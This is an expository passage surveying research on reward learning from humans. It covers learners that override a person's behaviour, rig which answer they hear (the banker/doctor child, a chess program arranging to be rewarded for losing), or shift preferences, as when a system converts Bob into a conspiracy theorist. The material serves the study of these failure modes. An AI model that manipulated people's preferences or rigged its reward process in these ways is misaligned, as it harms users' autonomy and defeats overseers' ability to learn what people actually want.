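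This removes the need for prior coordination, but the person has to follow a suitable learning algorithm too, and the assistant sees the reward after every round. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. This excludes a commuter who comes to like doughnuts because the assistant keeps serving them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without this restriction.

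Some behaviour doesn't match any strategy in the game. Suppose the commuter chooses soup over salad, salad over a doughnut, and a doughnut over soup. Offered all three, they choose the doughnut half of the time, salad a third of the time and soup the rest. The assistant is deciding between two utilities, one that ranks salad first and one that ranks the doughnut first, and both rank soup last. Including soup carries a small penalty, so the assistant offers only the other two. The commuter picks salad, and the assistant becomes confident that salad is best. If it had offered all three, the doughnut would have seemed best. An assistant that assumes the commuter plays well has no reason to run the test that would reveal the cycle, even if it could predict every choice.

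### Overriding what a person does

A more powerful learner could change the person's behaviour directly. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models this with a switch. When it is off, the person follows the best policy for their reward $R$. When it is on, they follow $\pi^a$, the best policy for a reward $R^a$ that the learner has chosen. The switch could stand for anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery.

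We cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether they now want $R^a$ and are pursuing it rationally, or still want $R$ and have lost control of what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action *overrides* the person's reward if it puts them in a situation where their policy has high regret under $R$.

Suppose the learner gives only a small probability $\epsilon$ to the idea that the switch changes what the person wants. Leaving it off earns $V_R^*$, the most that any policy can collect under $R$. Turning it on has an expected value of

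$$\epsilon\,V_{R^a}^*+(1-\epsilon)\,V_R^{\pi^a}.$$

This can be higher if $R^a$ is easy to satisfy and pursuing it does little harm under $R$. Suppose the person gets a reward of 0.5 a day under $R$ and would get 1 a day under $R^a$. At $\epsilon=1\%$, overriding is worthwhile only if it lowers their reward under $R$ by less than 0.005 a day. At 20%, it is worthwhile even if it lowers that reward by 0.12 a day, almost a quarter of the original. A learner that treats all behaviour as nearly rational is close to $\epsilon=100\%$, because it takes whatever the person does afterwards as what they want.

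If a person makes mistakes, the learner gains by overriding that person even when it is certain of $R$. It can set $R^a=R$ and turn the person into a perfect planner. The tempted commuter would walk past the doughnut shop every evening, but would no longer be deciding for themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model has no concept of self-determination. Their definition of overriding also has no natural baseline that counts as not overriding, so leaving the commuter to give in to temptation is an override too.

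### Choosing which answer to hear

A learner can bias its conclusions without changing the person at all. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as their reward. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it pays 10 if the answer is "banker", while medicine pays 1 if the answer is "doctor". The kind of learning process depends on what the child knows about the parents:

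- **Uninfluenceable:** the parents agree, but the child does not know on which career. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled.
- **Unriggable but influenceable:** each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The choice of parent does not change the odds of "banker", but it can change the answer.
- **Riggable:** the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so can choose the reward by choosing the parent.

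In general, let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $\mu$ the environment. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ gives

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment. It is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average reward function that the learner will end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

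A riggable learner may accept a guaranteed loss. If the child loses one point by asking the mother, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been one point better under either career's reward. An unriggable process prevents this but still allows some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will be assigned a side by coin toss. If it can arrange beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins, it will, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable because the probability of being rewarded for a white win remains 50%.

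The parent example was tested on a small grid where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The table compares an ordinary learner with one that is rewarded according to what the mother would say if asked. The second learner's actions cannot change that answer, which it treats as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Reward of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|
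| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

This counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must decide in advance whose answer counts and in what circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process can also be wrong. For example, an assistant that serves whatever the tempted commuter would have bought without it cannot manipulate the evidence, but it will still serve doughnuts because temptation would have led the commuter to buy them.

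### When the preferences themselves change

The cases so far have had an original reward to protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward depend on the person's current "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at 100 once the system has made him a conspiracy theorist. Under his original reward, the system should never show him such material, but under his new one it always should.

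They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's evaluations should count, and find a problem with each.

| Evaluation that counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Over three steps or more, the best policy converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
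| Those the person would have held without the system | The system can't help them improve on these |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little except doing nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Rewards clickbait that the person later resents |
| One that the designers choose | Someone has to decide which is right |
| All that the person could come to hold, each of which must prefer the policy to inaction | For Bob, permits only inaction |

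Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the system were encouraging him to take up exercise, which he hates now and would come to love, many would side with the later Bob, even though the numbers could be identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not determine the right rule, so choosing one requires a normative assumption.

A learner also has to work out whether a preference has changed. If the commuter starts buying doughnuts unprompted after a month of being served them, they may have come to like doughnuts, or they may have got out of the habit of walking on to the salad bar. The learner can't tell from the purchases alone whether the commuter's utility has changed or the feedback mapping has.

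### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Designers can also change the mapping deliberately, so that people answer as the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this: displaying numbers, training people and rewording the question. They first taught people the rewards in a delivery game, then had them compare paths. To reword the question, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for summed reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

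In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game judged paths in a different game. The table compares each group with a control group. The last column compares how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

| Change | Target | People per group | Did answers fit the target better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Summed reward | 39–42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
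| Displayed numbers | Regret | 42–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

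Answers that fitted the model better did not always produce a better learned reward. After people were trained on summed reward, the learned reward did not improve, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity that such comparisons leave even when people follow the model. When people had to calculate regret and then learn a new game, their answers fitted no better, and the researchers suspect fatigue. The learned reward still improved in the regret case, but this may be chance in groups of ten.

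Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path led. The only significant shift was towards regret, which was not the target.

A more specific question can clarify a preference. Questions about "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" concern different aspects of the same utility, and a person can answer either without changing what they want. If the question doesn't specify one, the person has to choose which to answer and the learner has to guess which they chose. An assistant could likewise ask the commuter "Which would you enjoy more right now?" and "Which would you be glad to have chosen?", although someone would still have to decide which answer should guide the order.

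Displayed numbers are more likely to impose a preference. Outside an experiment, they would have to come from the learner's own estimate. If that estimate wrongly favoured doughnuts, a commuter who deferred to the display would choose doughnuts, and the choice would seem to confirm the error even though the learner's display had caused it.

A better fit to the model cannot show which of these has happened, because people who copy a display also fit the model well. A stronger test would train one group to judge by summed reward and another by regret, then infer each group's utility with the matching model. If training changes only how people express what they want, the two utilities should be compatible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave everyone the same reward before the comparisons began, so their experiments show that people can learn to express a given utility in different ways, but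 not whether training would alter preferences people already had.
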